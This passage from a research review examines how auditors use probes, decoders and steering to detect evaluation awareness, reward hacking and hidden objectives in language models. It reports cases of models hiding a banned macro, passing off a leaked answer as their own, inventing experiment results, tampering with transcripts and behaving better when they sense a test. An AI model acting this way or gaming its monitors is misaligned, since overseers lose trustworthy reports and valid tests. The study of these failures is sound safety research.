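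The newest figure is much higher. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The 43% includes only transcripts that scored 6 or more, where the readings connect the model's recognition that it is being evaluated to something it chose to do. Transcripts with weak signs of recognition, or with recognition unconnected to the model's actions, score between 2 and 5.

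| Model | What one count is | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A transcript with recognition at any of 50 tokens | 16% (destructive coding); 26% (SWE-bench Verified) | 4% of coding sessions; under 1% of chats |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A turn with unspoken recognition at one token | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A conversation with unspoken recognition in any turn | 28.7% | At most 1.5% of coding sessions |
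| Claude Mythos 5.2 | A transcript in which a judge links recognition to a choice | 43% | – |

The jump from 7% to 43% mostly reflects the change in counting, though the rise from 32% to 43% may well be real, since those four figures use the same scale. The 43% also involves more than whether recognition was present, because the judge decided from readings alone that it shaped a choice. cheema objects that the system card has little or nothing on how recognition changes the model's behaviour, by how much or even in which direction.

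Models that recognise a test do not always behave better. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave an AI investigator a decoder and asked it to find places where the model's internal states differed from what it wrote. In some transcripts, the model thought it was being tested, didn't mention it and behaved well. In others, it thought the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action. The investigator worked on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, so they are not a basis for estimating how common either pattern is.

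An auditor can learn something about how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior without reading its activations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as very tentative, using a coding task that tempts models to cheat. One version of the task included an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers only one task and a very blunt hint. It shows how Fable 5.2 responds when told it is being tested, but an auditor would still need activation readings to find out how often it notices a test unprompted and doesn't say so.

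### Signs that a model knows it is cheating

During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task whose instructions prohibited them, and put an unused variable, "No_macro_used", set to "True", at the top of its script. In the decoder's reading of the activations, this was a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", but the model's own text did not mention a trick. Anthropic calls such cases rare and did not test whether the thought of a grader affected what the model wrote.

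Anyone who reads the script can see both the macro and the false label. The activations add evidence about purpose, which an auditor can't check against the transcript. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, reports broader measurements, in which awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in deployment settings.

In another case, Mythos Preview was not supposed to look at database records containing the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to read the activations at each step. They found no worrying features active when the model wrote the query, but features for cheating and privileged information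 were strongly active once the answer appeared.

Anthropic took this to mean that the model found the answer by accident and then decided to exploit it. The activations are hardly needed to show that the model decided to exploit the answer, because it had written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The claim that it found the answer by accident is plausible but much less secure, because it depends on the autoencoder finding nothing, and autoencoders can miss things.

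Activations may be most useful for telling a lie from a mistake. An early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that one "wins decisively" in its runs. It had no tools for running code, so the statement was false, but the transcript doesn't show whether the model was lying or confused about what it had done. According to the decoder's description, the model "never actually ran it in the session" and was making up a story about an experiment. Anthropic interprets this as the model being aware of the fabrication. That seems reasonable, though the decoder might have inferred from the surrounding context that no experiment took place, even if the audited model had not registered this.

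### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Decoding takes too much compute to check everything a model does. In September 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reported on probes meant to detect reward hacking in real time with little compute. It tested three of the most capable models with public weights, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents. The models reward hacked in between 50% and 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

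That range covers varied behaviour. Goodfire's examples are recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently. The last is clearly cheating, but a model could reason about hidden tests and still write an honest solution, so the high rates are not evidence that these models steal answers in most of their work.

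Goodfire found that the probes caught reward hacking that language models missed when monitoring the chain of thought, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data. One argument for probes is that monitoring with a second language model is slow and expensive at the scale of modern agents. Anthropic's investigation of recent security incidents, for example, covered 481 million transcripts. The other argument is that models can influence the text a monitor reads. Goodfire cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026 and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

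When a probe flags an attempt that the monitor cleared, either the monitor missed cheating or the probe raised a false alarm, and an auditor needs separate evidence to tell which. That evidence is fairly easy to get for copied solutions, because the auditor can compare the submitted code with the published answer. It may not exist when the probe flags thoughts about hidden tests that never appear in the model's text.

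Cheating is so common on these benchmarks that even a mediocre probe would look accurate. If a probe caught 90% of cheating and wrongly flagged 10% of honest attempts, at least 90% of its flags on these benchmarks would be correct. In ordinary use, if 1% of attempts involved cheating, only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Benchmarks where nearly every attempt is a hack also contain few honest attempts for measuring false alarms. The probes look better suited to training than to an audit looking for rare misconduct, because cheating is frequent in training and Goodfire hopes to use them there to pause runs and repair faulty tasks.

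### Looking for a planted objective

Nobody knows in advance what an audit of a real model should find, so researchers can train a model to have a hidden trait and then ask auditors to look for it. Marks and colleagues built such a model from Claude Haiku 3.5, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to compare auditing tools.

The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Some of the biases were harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, while others were harmful, such as marking down advice to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model had learned that its habits exploited errors in reward models, rather than just list the strange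 habits.

In earlier experiments, automated auditors succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented study, and failed when the autoencoder's training data omitted the study. The autoencoder may have been acting as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their decoder and a new autoencoder on general text only. Their auditor, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the suspect model and use different sets of tools. Anthropic reports that the auditor, when it had no training data, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the decoder. Without the decoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

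The auditor still relied partly on ordinary prompting. In a typical success, the auditor asked for something like a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply, and decoded activations from across that reply. In some of its descriptions, the decoder then identified the habit as an instance of "known reward model biases". The decoder helped the auditor connect the habits but did not significantly increase the number found.

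Searching the training data was a very effective alternative. An auditor with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. The decoder gave no benefit there, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as almost a distraction. Auditors with data from both stages did worse because they assumed the problem lay in the second stage and mostly searched there. The decoder did help these auditors. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition.

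At a success rate of 12% to 15%, a single audit will usually miss the objective. Ten independent runs at 13% each would have about a 75% chance of at least one success, but someone would have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. The graders in the experiment could do this because they already knew the objective.

Two features of the set-up favoured the decoder. First, the researchers added a scoring rule to credit evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. The change was sensible, and they checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand, but it makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones. Second, the decoder began as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. When a description named the study, that information might have come from the recorded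 activation or from the decoder's weights. Either way, the description is a useful clue for an auditor looking for a hidden objective, but this uncertainty makes it weaker evidence that the model was representing the study at that moment.

### Evidence from traits that nobody planted

Planted traits may be easier to find than natural ones. The hidden-objective model was trained on documents that spelled out its objective. A model that became deceptive by accident might have no such documents in its training data, and its bad behaviour might not stem from a single idea. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and treats the results cautiously.

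The best reply comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language, a fault that nobody had planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded activations from five such transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model produced any of it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to have classed the user as a non-native English speaker based on slight, misleading cues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

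Unlike the readings of test recognition, this explanation was checked against evidence outside the model. But the activations explained a fault that was already visible, which is easier than discovering a hidden one. Confirming the explanation also required the training data, which read-only activation access doesn't include.

Readings can also make a model look less guilty. In another transcript, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a calculator that the researchers had secretly rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could look like deception about the calculator's result. The decoder's output suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch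 but had not planned to deceive. A second method, which uses gradients to trace how internal features contribute to an answer, gave further evidence that the model had worked out 491 beforehand.

Another objection is that most of the people taking these readings work for the developer. They know the model well, build the decoder and choose which examples to publish, so an outsider might do worse with the same recordings. Commercial bias seems less of a worry for findings that models recognize tests, because high recognition rates make the developer's own safety tests look less reliable. But selection is a serious problem for the individual transcripts, which researchers picked because they were striking.

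Goodfire's work shows that outsiders can find signals in models they didn't build. Goodfire could do this because the three models have public weights, which gave it far more than read-only access. In the planted-objective audit, the auditor was closer to an outsider's position in one respect, because it started without knowing the answer. But the auditor had a decoder made from the suspect model's weights, and only the developer of a closed model could supply one.

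Outside testers can also find serious misconduct by watching what a model does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and the institute identified it from the model's actions. Activations would be more useful for finding out whether the model represented its targets as real.

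## Can readings alone show what causes a model's behaviour?

Recorded activations can show that a model represented "this is a test" while it left the files alone, but they usually can't show that this was why it left them alone. A model may compute something and carry it through many layers without ever using it to choose an answer, and a probe will still find it.

Researchers often write as if correlation and causation were the same. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports a review of 186 claims about models' internals from 50 papers. About half of the claims used wording that could mean more than the evidence supported. This figure is rough because the reviewers relied partly on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

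### Information that a model carries but doesn't use

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training a probe to predict the labels from activations. The model has no reason to represent random labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The useful figure is then

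selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so the 95% is weak evidence about the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same label in a control task.

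A selective probe may still be finding information that was already in the text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans found activity that predicted human emotions. The researchers probed BERT, an older language model, for whether film reviews were positive, and did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. The probes on the trained model beat guessing at every layer, but they did not beat the probes on the random copies by a statistically reliable margin at any layer. Even an untrained network produces different activations for "awful" and "superb", and a probe can learn to tell them apart. An auditor with read-only access could run a control task without help, but would need the developer to record activations from a randomised copy.

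In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT used the information that probes found in its activations. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the direction it found from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. Probes could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet word prediction accuracy stayed at 94% after that information was deleted. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut it from 94% to 12%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was not reliably related to how much BERT depended on the property. They deleted the information just before the output, so earlier layers may still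 have used the information about phrase starts.

An auditor relying on probes can also overlook activations that affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Replacing activations in the middle layers changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from certain activations, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer.

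In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues found something similar inside a single probe. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction of a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into features, and compared these with the features that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features changed up to 27% of answers, while removing an equal number that only the probe relied on changed 6%. Choosing features partly by how active they were, rather than by the probe's direction alone, raised the 6% to almost 18%. The researchers could therefore use recordings to pick better candidates, but had to remove the features to find out which ones affected the answers.

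### Observing a state and setting it

From recordings of an activation *h* and the model's output *y*, an auditor can estimate P(*y* | *h*), the share of cases with activation *h* that end in *y*. But a causal claim is about P(*y* | do(*h*)), the share of cases that would end in *y* if someone set the activation to *h*.

Suppose an auditor records 1,000 runs of the coding model. In half of them the files look important, and the model spares the files in 90% of those runs and 50% of the others. Test recognition has no effect on whether it spares them. But people who write tests tend to use important-looking files, so the recognition signal appears in 400 of the 500 runs with important-looking files and only 100 of the others. The files survive in 82% of runs with the signal and 58% of runs without it. Removing the signal from every run would leave the overall survival rate at 70%, even though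 this gap makes the signal appear to have a large effect.

The auditor can correct for this by comparing like with like. Among runs with important files, 90% survive with or without the signal. In general, if *c* stands for the common causes,

P(*y* | do(*h*)) = Σ P(*y* | *h*, *c*) P(*c*)

where the sum runs over the values of *c*. So recordings can sometimes support a causal claim. But the formula works only if *c* includes every common cause and the signal appears both with and without each of them. The second condition fails completely in the next example.

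### Two models with identical recordings

Suppose two coding models, A and B, each have two internal values, *a* and *b*. In both models, *a* is 1 when the model registers that it is in a test, and *b* is 1 when it registers that the files are important. Model A leaves the files intact when *a* is 1, and Model B does so when *b* is 1. All the auditor's tests involve important files, and all the ordinary tasks used for comparison involve disposable ones.

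| | *a* | *b* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with important files | 1 | 1 | Spares | Spares |
| Ordinary work with disposable files | 0 | 0 | Deletes | Deletes |
| Test with important files, *a* forced to 0 | 0 | 1 | Deletes | Spares |

A read-only auditor has recorded only the first two rows, where the models match in every column. They differ only in the third row. The difference matters because Model A deletes a customer's important files whenever it sees no sign of a test, while Model B protects them.

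Let the score for sparing the files be *y* = *w*ₐ*a* + *w*ᵦ*b*, where *w*ₐ is 1 and *w*ᵦ is 0 in Model A, and the reverse in Model B. Since *a* equals *b* in every recording, *y* = (*w*ₐ + *w*ᵦ)*a*. An auditor can therefore determine from the recordings that the two weights sum to 1, but not the value of each. Someone with enough varied recordings might be able to work out some of a model's weights, but in these recordings *a* and *b* never differ. A gradient would distinguish the two models, because ∂*y*/∂*a* is 1 in Model A and 0 in Model B. In a real network, though, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes.

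### Why more of the same recordings don't help

The text and the weights determine a model's activations. Running the same prompt again gives the same *a* and *b*, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the model picks different tokens, they become part of the text that determines the next activations. New prompts help only if *a* and *b* diverge in some of them. If that happens in 1% of prompts from a given source, 300 prompts have a 95% chance of including at least one. If *a* and *b* never diverge in prompts from that source, recording more of those prompts doesn't help.

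*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version of this for simple causal models made of on-off variables. If two models fit all the observations but disagree about some share of the possible interventions, any method that uses observations alone has a worst-case expected error of at least half that share. On a test prompt, an auditor of the coding model could force *a* to 0, *b* to 0, or both. Models A and B disagree about two of these three interventions. Whatever the auditor guesses, the expected error is a third or more for at least one of the models, and more recordings from the same source can't lower that minimum.

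### Choosing prompts that pull the explanations apart

The best reply is that auditors can write new prompts without directly altering any activations. For example, they could put important files into a task that looks like ordinary work. If the recordings confirm that *a* is now 0 and *b* is still 1, Model A will delete the files and Model B won't.

Khanzadeh and colleagues used carefully chosen inputs to distinguish between competing explanations of a model's behaviour. They trained image classifiers on pictures of three digits in which the ink colour varied with the size of the digit. After 60,000 examples, the classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit, the answers didn't match the digit's shape 26% of the time, as often as a rule based on colour would. Their method picks edits on which the remaining explanations disagree, and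 it needed about 14 edits per picture to rule out every rival explanation that a permitted edit could expose. The method's guarantee holds only if the list of explanations includes the true one. It failed without warning in some networks that bypassed a unit on which every listed explanation relied, although 20 extra random interventions exposed 69% of these failures.

An auditor can only distinguish between explanations they have thought of. Devbunova's second probe, trained to ignore benchmark formatting, classified none of 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests. Llama 3.1 8B may not recognise those prompts as tests, or the probe may have learned something narrower than test recognition. Using matched prompts doesn't remove the difficulty. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that when identical tasks were wrapped in different announcements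 of a test, the direction found depended on the announcement.

Changing a prompt changes many activations at once. If a model deletes files more often when a task looks like ordinary work, an auditor can conclude, even with black-box access, that the change in the prompt caused the difference. But this comparison doesn't show whether the behaviour changed because the model was less likely to recognise a test or because something else changed too, such as how urgent the task seemed.

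Some internal states have the same value as each other on every possible input, so readings alone cannot show which of them causes the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two internal values, *A* and *B*, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The explanations "*A* produces the output", "*B* produces the output" and "both do" all fit every input. Forcing *A* to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation based on *B* alone. The ambiguity is harmless to an auditor who only wants to predict behaviour, because all three explanations predict the same output for every input. But a developer who tried to fix the model by suppressing *A* would not change its output, because *B* would still produce it.

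### Timing, dose and agreement across prompts

An auditor can also look at when a signal appears. If signs of test recognition first appear after the model has written the command that spares the files, and the probe would have caught an earlier signal, that is good evidence that the recognition didn't cause the command. A signal that appears before the decision could still be a by-product of whatever caused the decision. For example, the decoder's early mentions of Russian in Claude Opus 4.6 are consistent with causation but don't prove it.

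Auditors can also check whether the behaviour varies with the strength of the signal. Suppose the files survive in 30% of runs with a weak recognition signal, 60% with a moderate one and 90% with a strong one. The signal could be causing this pattern, but the pattern could also appear because test writers tend to use more important files in more elaborate tests. If the survival rate were the same at every signal strength, that would be evidence against a causal effect, unless the effect switches on at a threshold and every run in the sample was already past it.

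Agreement across scenarios by many writers makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't rule out a cause that all the scenarios share. One obvious shared cause is the presence of important files, which any test of whether a model deletes important files has to contain.

When the model mentions the test in writing, random variation between runs can provide causal evidence without any change to the activations. Suppose the auditor restarts the model many times from the same point in a transcript, and some runs continue with "this looks like a test". Everything before that point is identical, so a difference in how often the files survive is an effect of those words. This method only shows the effect of what the model wrote, so it doesn't cover the harder cases, where the model recognises the test without saying so.

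### What assumptions about the architecture add

Unlike researchers who study people, auditors can record everything that influences a model's output, apart from chance in the choice of tokens. A full recording of one layer, covering every token so far, is enough, because it contains everything that the later layers use. The auditor therefore knows that the cause is somewhere in the recording, but still has to work out which part matters.

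Assumptions about how models store information can narrow the search for causes. *Causality is Key* describes a sparse autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. If its assumptions hold, the autoencoder provably recovers the concepts that vary separately in those pairs. If sentiment and topic always change together, for example, it recovers a mixture of the two. The guarantee is useful, but the auditor still needs varied prompts and has to check that the assumptions fit the model.

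Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help with Models A and B, which are equally simple. In the example with two copied values, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that no rule treating *A* and *B* alike can choose between them, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

### Causal abstraction and the problem of too many explanations

Causal abstraction is a more demanding way to test an explanation. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm, such as "recognise a test, then leave the files alone", and maps the model's activations to the algorithm's steps. The researcher then copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) brought many interpretability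 methods, including sparse autoencoders and steering, under this theory.

The result depends on which maps the researcher allows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak conditions if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They got 100% accuracy from language models with random weights on a task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. Allowing only linear maps avoids this result, but the conclusion then depends on the model storing the relevant information linearly.

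Many explanations can pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. The networks were tiny, however, and the totals exaggerate the disagreement because two explanations count as rivals even if they differ by a single connection.

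Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a milder version in three small language models. The questions took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to his enemy, Scar. Overwriting 12 selected neurons often made the model prefer the halfway answer, Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 combinations of these neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting all 12 changed the preferred answer, two combinations with no neurons in common each changed it on their own. This was more common when the model's original answer had been uncertain.

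The same ambiguity affects directions in activations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that many different directions can have the same effect on a model's output, though only under an approximation that suits small changes. In the paper's experiments, adding random perpendicular directions to a steering direction made little difference to the text. This fits the proof, but it could also mean that the steering itself had little effect.

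These results weaken the claim that someone has found *the* mechanism behind a behaviour more than they weaken the narrower claims an auditor needs. For a given model, set of prompts and way of changing the signal, forcing the test-recognition signal to zero either changes how often files survive or it doesn't. The auditor can find out which without a unique account of the whole network, but needs permission to change the signal. Interpreting the result still takes assumptions, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state them. One is that overwriting an activation doesn't switch on a pathway that is normally dormant. Another is that the model has no second copy of the signal. If it does have one, the files may survive just as often after the auditor removes the first copy, even though the model is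 sparing them because it recognises the test.

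## What can an auditor learn by changing activations?

An auditor who can overwrite activations can weaken the test-recognition signal in the coding model, rerun the file-deletion test and count how often the model deletes the files. If it deletes them more often than after an equally large but meaningless change to the activations, the signal probably contributed to the good behaviour. When Anthropic ran experiments like this on several Claude models, misbehaviour usually rose, but modestly and mostly in a few categories. In Claude Mythos 5, some of the meaningless changes had effects of similar size.

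### Copying an activation from one run to another

Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The auditor writes two prompts of equal length that both involve important files and differ only in whether the coding task looks like a test. They run the test-like prompt and save the activation at one layer and one token. They then run the ordinary prompt up to the same layer, replace the activation at the same token with the saved one, and run the remaining layers.

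Suppose the files survive in 90% of runs on the test prompt, 30% on the ordinary prompt, and 75% on the ordinary prompt with the patch. The patch restores this share of the difference:

(75 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 0.75

So something in that one activation is enough to produce three-quarters of the difference between these two prompts. To check whether the model needs that activation to spare the files, an auditor can copy the other way, from the ordinary run into the test run.

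A patch shows the auditor where the relevant information is, but not what it is. If the test prompt is also more formal, the patch copies the formality along with the test recognition. A patch can also be too big to be informative. Copying a whole layer at every token always restores the whole difference in what the model writes next, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received in the test run. Auditors therefore narrow the patch to one token, component or direction and see how much of the effect remains.

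### Removing a direction or pushing along it

Ablation removes a component of the model or a direction in its activations. If *u* is a direction of length 1, removing it means computing

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

With *h* = (3, 4) and *u* = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). But zero may be an unusual value along *u*. If activations on ordinary tasks average 1 in that direction, a gentler version sets the component to that average, giving (1, 4). If the files then survive less often, the model was relying on that direction for these prompts. If nothing changes, either the model doesn't use the direction or the same information is available elsewhere in the model.

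Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *v* is often the same difference-of-means direction used as a probe. A positive *α* strengthens whatever *v* represents and a negative *α* weakens it. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not the signal was already there. With *v* = (1, 0) and *α* = −2, the activation (3, 4) becomes (1, 4), but (0.5, 4) becomes (−1.5, 4), whose first coordinate may be lower than any the model produces by itself. If behaviour changes after steering, the auditor can conclude that moving activations along *v* has an effect. To conclude that the model's own signal has that effect, the auditor also needs evidence that the steered activations stayed within the model's normal range.

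### What to compare the result with

Any large enough push can change what a model does, so researchers also push by the same amount along unrelated directions. Suppose the files survive in 80% of unsteered runs, 60% after the auditor weakens test recognition and 70% after an unrelated push. Then only 10 points of the 20-point drop are specific to the chosen direction. A single unrelated direction is a poor comparison, because it may happen to affect the behavior. With five, a chosen direction that was no more special than the others would still have the largest effect one time in six. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 unrelated directions.

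The auditor should also check that the model can still complete ordinary coding tasks under the same change to its activations. A model too damaged to write a working delete command will not delete any files, and an impaired one may delete files by accident.

The auditor should also confirm that test recognition actually fell, preferably with a different tool from the one that supplied the direction. A second check is to apply the push to tasks that show no sign of being tests, where behaviour should barely change because there is little recognition to remove. If the model deletes more files on those tasks as well, the direction probably affects its caution in general.

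### Suppressing test recognition in Claude models

The method has worked on a model whose behaviour in deployment was already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints (notes about kinds of data) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector made the model act during evaluations as though it were deployed. However, the training documents explicitly described the habit, and a habit that arose by accident might be harder to switch off.

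In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of the features that had become more prominent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during alignment training. Suppressing a feature for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a commentary on interpretability research, reports that the misalignment score rose from 0% to 8% after researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector.

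Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the method in more detail. The researchers built directions from contrasting pairs of prompts. In one pair, called "Testing vs. Conversation", the first prompt described an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second described an AI having a conversation. Another pair contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one, and the researchers built two more directions from Hua and colleagues' prompts. They then subtracted each direction at every layer during Anthropic's automated audits of the model.

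At a strength of 1.0, each push would have been as large as the average activation in the middle layer. The researchers used 0.1, roughly the most they could apply without odd output. Pushes of this size can still add up, because each layer passes its result on to the next. For comparison, they also built control directions from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

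Only "Testing vs. Conversation" had a clear effect. It cut the model's remarks about being tested and moderately raised misbehaviour, to a rate above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but below Sonnet 4.5's. Most of the rise came from the model cooperating with misuse and with harmful instructions in the system prompt. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every change to the activations.

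The blackmail result may not show what the model would do if it didn't recognise the test. Suppression nearly eliminated the model's remarks about tests, but unspoken recognition still appeared fairly common when the researchers used an activation oracle to check for it on 50 random tokens per transcript. The oracle may have inferred a test from the contrived scenario even if the model had stopped representing one, or the model may still have recognised the test.

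Anthropic offers two explanations for the rise in cooperation with misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, so the same suspicion would help it resist misuse in real use. The decoder readings by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are some evidence against the second explanation, because they showed little test recognition even in real conversations flagged for harmful content, though they could have missed it.

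Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, using the directions for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing these three directions moderately increased misbehaviour, again mainly cooperation with misuse. The resulting rate was lower than the normal rates for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Average deception scores rose slightly because of small changes in the grader's ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported modest effects on deception and important omissions, slightly larger than in previous models.

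The evidence for Mythos 5 is less clear. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, suppressing the direction for behaving differently when observed clearly reduced remarks about tests and increased misbehaviour. Suppressing the monitoring direction also increased misbehaviour, but didn't reliably reduce the remarks. Suppressing "Testing vs. Conversation", the direction that mattered most in Opus 4.6, had no more effect than the controls. Five control directions had effects on misbehaviour comparable to or smaller than that of the strongest test-related direction, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the model recognising tests less.

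| Model | Strength | Largest increases | Little or no increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.1 | Cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts | Blackmail, research sabotage, framing for crimes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 0.1 | Cooperation with misuse | Power-seeking, self-preservation |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.01 | Accepting unverifiable authorisation, bypassing approval steps | Help with weapons of mass destruction |

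These experiments don't establish a trend from one model to the next. The change to Mythos 5's activations was a tenth as strong, and Anthropic used 200 scenarios chosen partly because they tended to make the model mention tests. Anthropic also reports only modest behavioural effects of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5, even though that model mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors.

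In the Mythos 5 transcripts that steering changed most, the model's written reasoning often identified a concern, but the model then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that recognizing a test may do more to make the model act on a concern than to make it notice one. If the same is true of the coding model, an auditor might see it write "these files look important" and then delete them.

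### Does an unchanged score rule out sandbagging?

The researchers also tested Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They suppressed evaluation awareness, and separately the tendency to refuse, while the model answered questions about laboratory protocols and cloning. Neither change significantly affected its scores. Anthropic rightly describes this as no evidence of sandbagging. It would be strong evidence against sandbagging only if the same changes were known to restore the scores of a model that does sandbag.

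*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports a negative result from a preliminary experiment on one model with 8 billion weights that was prompted to sandbag. Its author warns that the steering may have been too weak to support a general conclusion. An auditor could test this further by steering at several strengths and including a model deliberately trained to underperform.

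### What makes a model take destructive actions

Anthropic also used steering in an experiment similar to the file-deletion test. Its researchers found real coding sessions in which Claude had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each transcript just before the destructive act and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there. Then they steered it with a large set of directions for emotions, character traits and other features.

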